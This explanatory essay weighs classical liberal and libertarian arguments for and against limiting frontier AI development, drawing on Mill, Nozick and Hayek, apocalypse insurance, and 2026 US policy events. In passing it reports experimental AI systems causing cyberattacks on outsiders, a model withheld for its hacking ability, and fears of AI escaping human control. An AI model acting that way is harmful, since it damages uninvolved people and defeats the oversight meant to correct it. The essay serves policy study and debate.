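# Classical liberal arguments for and against limits on frontier AI development

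## What do classical liberals believe, and which limits on AI labs are in dispute?

Classical liberalism is a political tradition that puts individual liberty first and limits the state to a few tasks. American legislators, officials and policy writers are arguing over whether government should restrict the development of the most capable AI systems, which a handful of companies build. Many opponents of restriction call themselves classical liberals or libertarians, and so do some supporters.

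The argument became more pressing after the US midterm elections of November 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) described incoming members who want heavy AI regulation and a president who prefers a light touch and can veto their bills.

### Classical liberals and libertarians

John Locke gave classical liberalism its first full statement in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people set up governments by consent to protect their lives, liberties and possessions, and that nobody may claim political power over others without that consent. Conway starts from this view in *Classical Liberalism* and concludes that the state's limited job is to stop people from constraining one another and to protect lawful property. Conway adds that the state may also supply a few public goods,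 such as roads and harbours, that a society seems unable to get any other way.

Libertarians in the stricter sense share classical liberals' confidence in markets but allow the state a smaller role. The philosopher Robert Nozick and the novelist Ayn Rand defended a "minimal state" that provides only police, courts and a military. On their view, even building public roads violates rights, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*. But Conway notes that "libertarian" can also be the modern name for a classical liberal, useful in countries where "liberal" has come to mean a supporter of extensive government.

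Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, distinguishes classical liberals from libertarians in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He jokes that "classical liberal" is mainly what "grown-up libertarians" call themselves to avoid being confused with the adolescent kind. More seriously, he says a classical liberal has libertarian impulses but has also thought about what the state is for, such as providing a stable business environment, infrastructure and national defence. Ball accepts both labels for himself, and also calls himself a conservative.

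Most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century accepted the licensing of professionals, health, safety and fire regulations, and rules for banks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996). A classical liberal in that tradition can't reject a licence for AI companies merely because it is a licence. A defender of the minimal state would find one harder to accept, because they would have to show that it is part of the work of the police or the army.

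### The presumption of liberty

Classical liberals and libertarians share a presumption of liberty, under which a person may act without first showing that the action is harmless, and anyone who wants to stop them must give a sufficient reason. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher, wrote that "the a priori assumption is in favour of freedom". According to *Liberty, Presumption of*, an entry in Cato's encyclopedia of libertarianism, a sufficient reason is either an existing rule against the act or a high enough probability that it would significantly harm someone else.

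The same entry defends the presumption with a logical argument that doesn't depend on valuing freedom. If people had to prove there was no good reason against an act before doing it, they could never finish, because the number of possible objections is endless. A challenger needs only one well-supported objection, so the burden of proof must fall on the challenger.

For AI, this means a company need not prove that its model will never hurt anyone, which would be impossible. The critic must present evidence of a specific danger. The strict form of the precautionary principle reverses this burden and forbids any action that might threaten public safety until whoever wants to take it proves it safe. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay that urges governments to prepare for regulation but avoid most of it for now, rejects the strict form because it ignores the harm that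 regulation itself can do.

The logical argument establishes who must give reasons first, but not how probable a harm must be to justify a limit on AI development, or whether that threshold should fall as the possible harm grows. Two people can hold the presumption with equal conviction and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe justifies a limit.

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't included in its price, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. Ball's example is an AI model that a criminal uses for a cyberattack costing $5 trillion. A developer worth $800 billion could not pay for the damage, and neither the developer nor its customers would have had much reason to consider that cost beforehand.

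Rules in advance apply before any harm occurs, as when a city inspects a building's fire exits before it opens. Remedies afterwards apply once somebody is hurt, usually through a lawsuit for damages. Classical liberals tend to prefer remedies because they leave people free to act until then and give a court an actual injury to examine. This preference weakens when the defendant cannot pay or the victims are no longer alive to sue.

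### Why frontier AI may endanger outsiders

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American examples. Each trains a model on enormous amounts of data, using enormous computing power, then tests what the model can do and decides whether to sell access to it. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only during testing, and some only later.

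One danger is misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but held it back from general release because it was so good at hacking. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft then joined an effort to fix the weaknesses Mythos had found in widely used software, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank leaders to an urgent meeting. Ball thinks AI help with biological weapons will probably become a real problem soon.

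Developers can also lose control of their own systems. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) report in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that in the summer of 2026, AI companies' badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The public had no access to the models. Few classical liberals share MacCarthy and Beier's view that government should oversee AI research, but the incidents matter on classical liberal terms too, because the victims had not bought or agreed to anything. The worst fear is that a far more capable system permanently escapes human correction, and humanity loses control of its future or dies out.

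Concentrated power is another concern. Winter and Bullock suggest that a truly transformative AI system might be as militarily important as nuclear fission. If only one government or company had such a system, it would have an advantage over everyone else that no constitution was designed to check.

People in this debate use "catastrophic risk" for very large losses of life or property, and "existential risk" for the narrower case of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Ball strictly separates the two, using "catastrophic risk" to mean extreme damage that people do with AI, and he is sceptical that AI itself will turn on humanity.

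### The limits on offer

Five kinds of proposal are in play.

- Permission to train or release: officials must approve a model before its developer may build it or offer it to the public, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.
- Outright bans: the law forbids some kinds of development altogether. Current versions, which Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, surveys, would pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, or prohibit superintelligence.
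- Liability: courts make a developer pay for harm after it happens, either only when the developer was careless (negligence) or even when it took reasonable care (strict liability).
- Reporting duties: developers must disclose facts such as their safety plans, serious incidents or the computing power they use. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, the subject of the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
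- Private inspection: government authorises private bodies to check whether a developer meets stated safety goals.

These categories overlap. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up pre-release testing of frontier models and described it as voluntary. Within weeks the government had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, including one named Fable, and the company had to shut them down for a time. OpenAI delayed one of its models after a reported request from the White House. By then, a scheme that began as cooperation looked much like licensing.

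### Three camps

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, represents those who oppose nearly all AI-specific rules. Under his approach, called "permissionless innovation", government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards, and developers otherwise need no permission to proceed. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to act promptly on a national AI framework that would promote growth. He warned against importing European-style regulation, quoting "paperwork favors the powerful".

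Cato's writers mostly take a similar position. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, holds that there are better ways to deal with the risks than shutting down innovation. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that applies economics to regulation, welcomed the June order for rejecting compulsory licences. Its director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, also warned in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that protects established firms and gives future administrations leverage over developers.

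Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen accept a narrow role for the state. Ball came to this position gradually. Hyperdimensional's *A Classical Liberal Framework for AI Regulation* introduced an article, largely finished in September 2023, in which Ball argued that existing law already anticipates most human misconduct and that the country needed no AI agency. Ball still opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans. The one exception is for catastrophic risk, partly because of the danger itself and partly out of fear that national-security officials will seize control of the technology if nobody has set limits for them first.

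In *A simple model of AI governance* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen accepts some limited government interference in AI as a way to avoid a full takeover. Cowen trusts private companies with strong AI more than any government, whichever party is in power, but expects a government with no say at all to "lunge and take over the whole thing". Cowen is not keen to slow AI development, and warns in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (The Free Press, 2026) that America's enemies won't slow down even if its government does. Cowen also takes the technology's potential seriously, having signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

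Ball complains that most libertarians who share his fear of the state have responded by denying that catastrophic risks exist. That description does not fit Cato, at least. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues at length against approval schemes, but then asks Congress for a statutory regime that covers "only significant risks" and puts regulators under constitutional checks. This position is closer to Ball's than the rhetoric on either side suggests.

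A third group has libertarian instincts but wants strong limits because its members think AI could kill everyone. They write mostly on forums such as LessWrong, where that fear has been common for years. The usual preference for waiting mostly doesn't persuade them, because nobody consents to extinction and no court could award damages for it. A reader's comment under *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how distrust of government can lead to support for strong limits. Cochrane, an economist, prefers competition and the rule of law to rules made in advance. The commenter, who generally admires Cochrane, agrees that government would regulate AI badly, and therefore favours an international pause, which demands less technical competence from officials. The commenter may not be a libertarian, but a libertarian could make the same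 argument.

So the camps differ less in philosophy than in their predictions of how likely AI is to cause a disaster and what the state will do if it has no defined role. Their views are closest on the events of June. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that even people who dislike Anthropic's views on regulation should oppose the action against the company, as the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports. Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

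### Four tests for a proposed limit

Four questions, all with roots in the tradition, make it possible to compare the proposals without first choosing a camp.

Classical liberals can ask whether a rule prevents harm to people who did not consent. This test comes from Mill's harm principle, which permits power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The test distinguishes a hospital patient whose records a hacker locks from a subscriber who takes a chatbot's bad advice, because the subscriber chose to use the chatbot.

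Friedrich Hayek's work raises the question of whether a rule requires knowledge that nobody has. Hayek, an economist whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as a classical liberal rather than a libertarian, argued that the knowledge needed to direct an economy is scattered among many people. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* applies his phrase "the fatal conceit" to attempts to design the outcome of AI before the technology has developed.

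One test of a rule is whose power it increases and whether general rules bind that power. The test draws on Locke's demand for the rule of law and on an older republican idea, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived, that a person is unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that someone never does. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, applies this worry to officials, whose power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. On Pettit's account, it also applies to the companies' power over others.

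Classical liberals ask whether a less coercive means would work. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool argued in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) that regulation should be a last recourse, that the would-be regulator should bear the burden of proof, and that enforcement should come after the fact. Pool was writing about electronic speech. His guideline carries less authority for AI, because it is open to dispute whether training a model that can break into banks' computer systems deserves the same protection as publishing a newsletter.

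A proposal can do well on one question and badly on another. A flat ban on training larger models requires officials to know relatively little, which is why the forum commenter liked the idea of a pause, but it is about as coercive as a rule can be. Voluntary testing seems less coercive, but Londoño judged the version that Washington ran in the summer of 2026 worse than a formal licence, because a company that lost its market had no published standard to meet and no procedure for appeal.

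## Can the harm principle justify limits before any harm has happened?

Most proposed limits on frontier developers would take effect before a model has hurt anybody. Opponents often treat that as reason enough to reject them, because they think a free society should punish harmful acts and leave other conduct alone. Mill and Nozick, however, both accepted that a community may sometimes stop a person whose conduct merely endangers others, although Nozick allowed the state far less power than Mill did. Neither gave a figure for how much danger justifies stopping someone.

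### Mill on definite risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill meant the harm principle as a limit on compulsion. He held that a person's own good gives others a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them. Because the principle permits force to prevent harm, it must permit some force before the harm occurs. It leaves open how likely and how specific the harm has to be.

Mill came closest to an answer in a passage about drunkenness in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. He thought society should not punish a man simply for being drunk, but should punish a soldier or policeman who is drunk on duty. In his view, "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", whether to one person or to the public, moves a case out of the territory of liberty and into that of morality or law. He contrasted this with "constructive" injury, where a person breaks no specific duty and hurts nobody in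 particular but makes himself less useful to society. He thought society should accept that inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

A risk can be definite even when harm is unlikely, since a drunk policeman gets through most shifts without disaster. The risk he creates seems to be definite because he has neglected a particular duty to people who depend on him. On that reading, a developer that tests a skilled hacking model on a badly isolated network creates a definite risk even if the model is unlikely to get out on any given day. The worry that chatbots will make the public intellectually lazy is much closer to constructive injury.

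A risk to others only gives society the right to consider interfering. Society must then ask whether interference would do more good than harm. Mill pointed out that the winner of a competitive examination causes real loss to the other candidates, yet the law protects them only against fraud, treachery and force. Translators who lose work to an AI system are in the same position as the losing candidates.

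Mill also treated trade differently from private conduct. He considered selling to the public a social act, and thought public control of producers legitimate in principle where it prevents adulteration or protects workers in dangerous jobs. He opposed most restrictions on producers because they fail to achieve their aims, and he thought a law that makes a product hard to get infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. His argument therefore doesn't give a frontier developer a strong personal right to build whatever it likes. Its customers have a better claim, and the developer's best argument against a limit is that it won't work.

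### The bridge and the poison seller

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argued that an officer who sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and has no time to warn him, may seize him and turn him back. Mill denied that this really infringes the man's liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the crossing is only risky, Mill thought the officer may warn him but must then let him choose, unless he is a child or delirious.

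Mill's argument for only warning a traveller about a dangerous bridge doesn't show that developers should only be warned about a possible AI disaster. Mill would let the traveller cross because he bears the risk himself, and nobody else can judge whether crossing is worth it to him. But if a developer runs a test that might disable a hospital's computers, the patients bear the risk and the developer decides whether to take it.

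Limits meant to prevent crime raise a harder problem. Mill counted precautions against crime among the undisputed functions of government, and thought that anyone who sees a person evidently preparing a crime may step in. He also warned that officials can abuse this preventive power far more easily than the power to punish, because almost anything a free person does could make some crime easier. The warning applies well to general-purpose AI, since the hacking ability that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos also helped companies repair their own software.

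Mill's example was poison. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly forbid anyone to make or sell it. But people also need it for innocent and useful purposes, so Mill considered ways to regulate its sale. He accepted a compulsory warning label, since no buyer could wish not to know that a substance is dangerous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate use.

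He proposed a register as a middle option between the two. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness. The register would barely inconvenience honest customers but would make it much harder for a murderer to escape detection.

Each measure has a rough equivalent for an AI model that could help an attacker. A published account of the model's dangerous abilities would work like the label. Identity checks and usage records for customers who want its most advanced hacking or biology functions would work like the register. Requiring official approval before anyone may use the model at all would resemble the certificate, and a classical liberal who follows Mill should be reluctant to demand it.

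The analogy has limits. A register deters a poisoner who fears arrest, but not one who is beyond the reach of the police or doesn't mind dying. Mill could accept that gap because a bottle of arsenic kills a household, but it is harder to accept if one customer could kill thousands. The register also fails when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because there is no longer a seller to keep it, and when a model does damage during its developer's own tests, because there is no buyer to record.

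Mill's remarks on pubs fit that last situation better. He would have allowed only people of good character to run them, and would have withdrawn the licence of a keeper who repeatedly allowed or could not prevent breaches of the peace. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs to make drink scarcer, because that would treat working people as children. By the same reasoning, government could set conditions on who runs a dangerous AI laboratory, but it could not ration AI to keep the public from using too much of it.

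### Nozick on risky acts

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, described each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent, for example by theft or assault. He admitted that actions that only risk crossing it "pose serious problems" for a natural-rights position like his own.

If every risk violated someone's rights, nobody could drive a car or install a gas boiler, because each carries some small chance of killing a neighbour. One possible solution is to forbid only acts whose expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a fixed amount. Nozick saw that this fails for his own tradition, which holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Suppose a life is worth $10 million, a figure in the range that US regulators use. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone then carries an expected harm of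 one cent, so it would be as forbidden as stealing a penny. Anyone who lives near a road bears more risk than that from other people's traffic. Nozick found no principled place to draw the line and thought nobody else had either.

A community can treat a risky act in one of three ways. It can forbid the act and punish it even when nothing goes wrong. It can permit the act but require the person to compensate anyone who gets hurt. Or it can permit the act but require the person to compensate everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not harm follows.

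Compensating only people who are injured is by far the cheapest system to run, and it is roughly what courts do, but it is not always enough. In Nozick's example, a stranger announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month afraid. If he said instead that he might take your car for a while and compensate you fully, you would probably stay calm. When only the injured are compensated, people who fear an assault that never comes get nothing, so the public has an interest in forbidding assaults outright. Nozick also pointed out that money can't make up for some injuries and that the person who causes the harm may be unable to pay.

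No one could compensate people for their extinction, and a large enough cyberattack could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Nozick added in a footnote that people may stop fearing a harm if its probability is low enough. So a community might reasonably forbid a venture when the risk is high and allow it, with compensation, when the risk is low.

The benefits of an activity also matter. A railway may endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette played with a gun that has enough chambers, yet people allow railways because they are worth having. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, proposed that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on one another, since each gains the same freedom that he grants. Such an agreement makes sense for cars, which most adults use, but it fits frontier AI badly because a handful of companies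 impose the risk and nobody else imposes a comparable one on them, even if millions of customers share the benefits.

Nozick also asked what society owes to people it stops from taking risks. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban on his driving is a heavy burden in a country built around cars. Nozick argued that the people made safer by the ban must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. Residents also owe nothing to a factory owner who is barred from using an efficient but very dangerous process near their homes, because he has lost only his most profitable option, not a normal part of life like driving.

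A frontier developer looks more like the factory owner than the epileptic, because a company barred from a dangerous training run can still sell its existing products. A disabled customer who depends on a model that officials withdraw has a stronger case for compensation. Nozick conceded that much depends on how one describes an act, since playing Russian roulette can also be described as "having fun". A developer could likewise describe a dangerous training run as only writing software.

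### The libertarian case against policing risk

Stricter libertarians think Nozick permits too much force against risky activities. The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, replied that once people may use such force "the sky is the limit". Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, defends a version of this reply. He would let people use force against an aggressive act, such as an armed robber trying to enter a house, but not against an act that only raises the chance of a crime, such as a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. He especially objects that Nozick permits force where nobody has enough information to know the risk.

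This is a serious argument against limits on AI developers, because a company that trains a model has attacked nobody and people dispute how large the danger is. But Warren concedes that his test would not obviously handle drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments", and frontier AI development is arguably such an experiment.

Warren also considers Professor Evil, who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether an imminent catastrophe justifies crossing someone's boundary. Warren thinks that killing a mad scientist to save the world is permissible, although he would count it mostly as self-defence. AI is a less clear case, because nobody can identify the act that would trigger a disaster, and the people who build the systems mostly say that they are trying to prevent one.

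Philosophers have kept working on the puzzle that Nozick left. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, traces part of the difficulty to the idea of risk, and distinguishes risk understood in terms of probability from risk understood in terms of what is normal. Applied to AI, the second idea would lead regulators to ask whether an accident would need some unusual explanation, given how a company actually runs its tests. An inspector could investigate that without first settling the probability of catastrophe.

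### Apocalypse insurance

A libertarian who fears extinction from AI proposed "apocalypse insurance" to show that a person can object to AI development without giving up any libertarian principle.

The argument starts with a factory whose lead dust threatens a neighbour's child. Most libertarians accept that the owner should pay for the damage. If the bill is large, the owner will look for another metal or a way to contain the dust.

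Some people could cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times everything they own. On average, one of them will cause it, so if each puts a tenth of their wealth into a common fund, the fund will cover the expected damage. This is the basic idea of liability insurance. The proposal treats taking such a risk without money or insurance as a form of theft, because the person keeps the gains when it goes well and leaves other people with the losses when it doesn't.

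Ordinary insurance fails when the accident would kill everyone. An insurer could sell cover against human extinction for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Developers must therefore compensate everyone they expose to the risk, and do so before any accident happens. A careful developer would pay less than a reckless one, and a company that could not afford the payments would have to stop.

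Nozick came close to this. He wrote that if nothing can compensate a person for death, the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk. He also noticed that people could benefit while alive from a payment due after their death by selling the right to it to a company that buys many such rights. That would work for road accidents. But nobody would buy a right to money payable after human extinction, so for this one risk people have to be paid in advance.

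At $10 million a life, the lives of the world's roughly 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion, or $10 per person, and that cost rises in proportion to the probability.

| Chance that a project kills everyone | Total payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $80 million | 1 cent |
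| One in a million | $80 billion | $10 |
| One in 100,000 | $800 billion | $100 |
| One in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $1,000 |
| One in 100 | $800 trillion | $100,000 |

Ball's hypothetical developer, worth $800 billion, would have to pay its entire value for a project with a 1 in 100,000 risk. At a risk of 1 in 100, it would owe roughly seven times the world's annual output. It would have to pay again for each new project with the same risk.

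These figures are only illustrative. The $10 million figure is based on what people accept for taking small risks, and it doesn't hold for large ones. Someone might accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death but refuse any sum for a one-in-six chance. The calculation also leaves out the value of people not yet born.

A company also can't get consent from everyone it puts at risk. It can't bargain with 8 billion people, and a single rich person who held out for an enormous sum could block development. If officials set the price instead, people would be compensated for a risk they never agreed to. Nozick distinguished payment that leaves a person no worse off from the higher price that the person could have bargained for, and he thought it unfair to give all the gains of a forced exchange to the side that forces it. When harm is highly probable, his reasoning favours prohibition over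 a price. In practice the two may have the same effect, since, as Mill observed of taxes on drink, every increase in cost is a prohibition to people who can't afford it.

A company might offer to pay with a share of the wealth its AI will create. But promising a slightly larger share of wealth that may never exist costs nothing today and gives the company no reason to be careful. The proposal's author never worked out the details and doesn't expect any society to adopt the scheme. He would prefer trading partners to shun uninsured developers, but he doubts they will, so he supports an AI shutdown that states enforce together.

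### Would every side effect count?

Critics reply that almost any act harms others in some way, so anyone who wants to stop an activity can invent an externality to justify doing so. For example, someone who believes that God punishes cities for homosexuality could demand that gay couples pay for hurricane damage.

Defenders of the proposal answer that the payment depends on a shared account of cause and effect that a court can examine, so it would cover lead dust but not divine punishment. They also accept that many small costs are not worth billing for. Mill's example of examination candidates shows that a person can suffer a real loss without having a claim against anyone.

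The reply defends the general principle, but it doesn't help much with extinction, because a court would have no agreed account of cause and effect to apply. Some libertarians object for that reason. They want simple rules against force and theft because such rules restrain government, and a charge for predicted harm would give officials wide discretion over whom to punish.

### The person who misuses the model

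Another objection is that the criminal who uses a model does the harm, not the developer who sells it. Similarly, the law doesn't usually hold a shop responsible for a burglary committed with a crowbar it sold.

This objection is strongest when the product is ordinary and a responsible adult decides how to use it. Mill still let the state impose duties on people who sold poison. He justified those duties by the harm they would prevent, and did not think they made the seller a murderer. Identity checks for a model's hacking functions can be justified in the same way. Lawsuits against the criminal are a poor substitute if the criminal is abroad or has no money, and how far lawsuits against the developer can fill the gap depends on the courts.

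The objection does not apply when a developer's own system does the damage, because there is no later wrongdoer. Nozick held that people may defend themselves proportionately even against an attacker who is not responsible for what he does. So a threatened person may act to prevent the harm without first deciding whether the AI system, or anyone at the company, is to blame.

### Lives that delay would cost

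Limits can also harm people. If AI would speed up the discovery of new medicines, a year's delay means that some people die who would otherwise have lived. Their deaths are as real as those from a future attack, but harder to count because nobody can tell which people the medicines would have saved.

Roughly 60 million people die each year, and cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average (1% of 8 billion). A one-year delay that achieved this would be worthwhile even if AI would otherwise have ended all death immediately. If the delay cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average, but it would lose more than that if a year's faster progress could prevent more than about 13% of deaths. If the whole risk were one in a million, it would amount to 8,000 expected deaths, and almost any real medical benefit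 would outweigh the benefit of a delay.

A stricter libertarian would reject this calculation. On a natural-rights view, failing to invent a medicine violates nobody's rights, whereas imposing a danger of death may. But the patient has a stronger claim than a right to have the medicine invented, because a ban also stops a willing buyer from dealing with a willing seller, and Mill cared most about the buyer. Someone who is dying may sensibly accept a large risk for the chance of a cure, but can't accept it on behalf of healthy neighbours.

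The comparison also assumes that delay reduces the danger, which may not be true if developers keep improving their methods during a pause and then train much larger models as soon as it ends. Fewer lives would be lost under a limit that targets the most dangerous work and exempts medical systems than under a general halt, if officials can tell the two apart.

### A disputed probability

In the price table, increasing the estimated risk from one in a million to one in a hundred moves the premium from a sum the largest companies could raise to one nobody could pay. People who agree on the principle can therefore disagree about whether it requires an $80 billion premium or a ban.

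We can't calculate a rate of human extinction from past cases because there are none. The proposal's author suggested large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on an outcome and the odds serve as a forecast. But nobody could collect on a winning bet on human extinction, just as nobody could collect on an insurance policy against it.

For Warren, uncertainty of this kind is a reason to withhold force. A developer could also argue that the presumption of liberty requires critics to prove a figure for the risk. But this standard would prevent limits on any danger that is both new and irreversible, because only the disaster itself could provide the proof. A more moderate position is to require specific evidence of how harm could come about, as with the drunk policeman, and to match the strength of the limit to that evidence.

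### Why some libertarians want regulation anyway

Some libertarians who expect AI to kill everyone by default see a benefit in the effect of regulation they usually complain about, which is that it slows technology and growth. Slower AI development would give researchers more time to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, even if the safety tests that regulation requires don't work.

That argument answers the general complaint that government intervention makes things worse, but not objections to the effects of a particular intervention. Suppose that without regulation AI arrives in ten years, with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a good future. With regulation it arrives in twenty years, and the chance that researchers solve the technical problem doubles to 20%. If three-quarters of those successes would end in dictatorship, because the state controls the technology,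 the chance of a good future falls to 5%. A libertarian with those beliefs should oppose the regulation despite the extra time. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that even someone who is very pessimistic about AI has to weigh the danger from government power.

### What the 2026 incidents change

The cyberattacks of summer 2026, which began in AI companies' own experiments, weaken the claim that the harms of frontier AI development are all hypothetical. No customer had misused a product, so a rule that applied only at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent them.

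For Mill's purposes, the risk that a badly run test will harm outsiders is now definite, and a classical liberal can support precautions against it without taking a view on extinction. The incidents are much weaker evidence that extinction is likely. The damage was ordinary and money can largely repair it, and a system that attacks a website is still far from one that humans can never bring back under control. But regulators and insurers now have a record of real failures from which to estimate how often companies lose control of a test.

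Mill also approved a narrower kind of limit, based on a person's past conduct. He thought it legitimate to place a special restriction on a man convicted of drunken violence, and to punish him if he got drunk again, even though other people could drink as they pleased. A developer whose tests have already harmed outsiders could likewise face stricter conditions than its competitors. Such a rule would respect the presumption of liberty better than a restriction on the whole industry, but it would do nothing about a developer whose first serious failure is catastrophic.

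## Does anyone know enough to regulate frontier AI well?

A classical liberal can accept that a badly run AI laboratory endangers outsiders and still doubt that government could write a good rule for it. Officials would need to know which experiments are dangerous, which precautions work, and what the public would lose if a company stopped. Opponents of AI rules usually take this argument from Hayek, who developed it against socialist planning.

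### How a price carries knowledge

Economists in the 1930s and 1940s argued about whether a government board could run an economy as well as markets do. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could have the facts it needed, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads. An estate agent knows which flat is about to fall vacant, and a shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty. Statistics can't capture much of this knowledge because they group together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may decide what someone should do.

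Hayek's main example is tin. If a mine floods, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning company that has never heard of the mine sees the higher price and moves some of its products into glass jars. Glass then becomes a little more expensive, so people who use glass adjust too. Soon thousands of people are using less tin, and hardly any of them know why. They needed to know only the price, which reflected what a few people near the mine knew.

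Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. Knowing whether an AI model can break into a bank's computers looks more like scientific knowledge than like the estate agent's knowledge of vacant flats, because a repeatable test can answer the question.

### Competition as a way of finding out

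Hayek later added an argument about knowledge that nobody has yet. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, he pointed out that nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. He thought the same of competition in business. Companies try things, and the results show which goods people want and who can make them cheaply.

Competition leads to this kind of discovery by disappointing people's expectations. A seller who guesses wrong loses money and changes plans, and Hayek thought these corrections bring people's plans into line with one another. He also admitted that nobody can prove the benefit in any particular case, because nobody knows what there was to discover. The best available evidence comes from comparing whole societies that rely on competition with societies that don't.

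In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, the economist Ulrich Witt (2013) separates two claims he attributes to Hayek's followers, that free markets use knowledge people already have and that they create more of it through innovation. Opponents of AI rules rely mostly on the claim about innovation, arguing that nobody can know what AI is good for, or what is wrong with it, until many people have tried it.

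### The case against AI rules

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives the fullest legal version of the argument. Lawmakers need both scientific facts and knowledge of people's circumstances and preferences to write a rule that leaves people better off. A good rule for self-driving cars would depend on how well the sensors work, but also on local roads and weather, and on how much danger each person will accept for convenience. Dickinson thinks officials can't collect knowledge of circumstances and preferences even in principle, because some of it doesn't exist until people have to choose. For example, after buying a house, he did not know how much fire insurance he wanted until he decided.

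A law made without this knowledge imposes a guess and punishes anyone who tries something else. Dickinson would therefore leave new technologies mostly to old, general rules against fraud, carelessness and broken contracts, which courts can apply to new facts one case at a time. He thinks new laws should be rare, modest and general.

His argument is strong when he asks whether fewer deceptive political deepfakes would be worth the loss of some AI-made parody. He says that nobody knows, which is fair because people value parody and honesty differently. But legislators already know that hospital patients don't want hackers to lock their records. Another of his examples, the century-old disagreement about whether moderate drinking is healthy, mostly reflects a gap in science. It supports caution, but better studies could shrink that gap, while the ignorance Hayek described is permanent.

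*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, an International Center for Law & Economics essay published after President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, makes a broader version of the same argument. Americans were debating whether Washington or the states should regulate AI, and the essay says neither can do it effectively, because regulators do not know what AI should become, and even if they did, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control. In *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, written for the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, Depp adds that AI's most important dangers often stay hidden until people use it. He would rely on customers, who can leave a company that proves unreliable or unsafe.

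A regulator who had to decide what AI should become would face Hayek's knowledge problem. Most proposals for regulating frontier developers are much narrower. An official can forbid a company from letting an experimental system attack other people's computers without having any opinion about the future of AI.

The economist James Broughel accepts that some rules may be necessary, but he puts the burden of proof on supporters of regulation. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, he asks them to show that a serious problem exists, define the result they want, list several ways of reaching it, and compare them, including the dangers each remedy creates. He notes that European rules on genetically modified crops may have delayed golden rice, a crop bred to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by as much as ten years.

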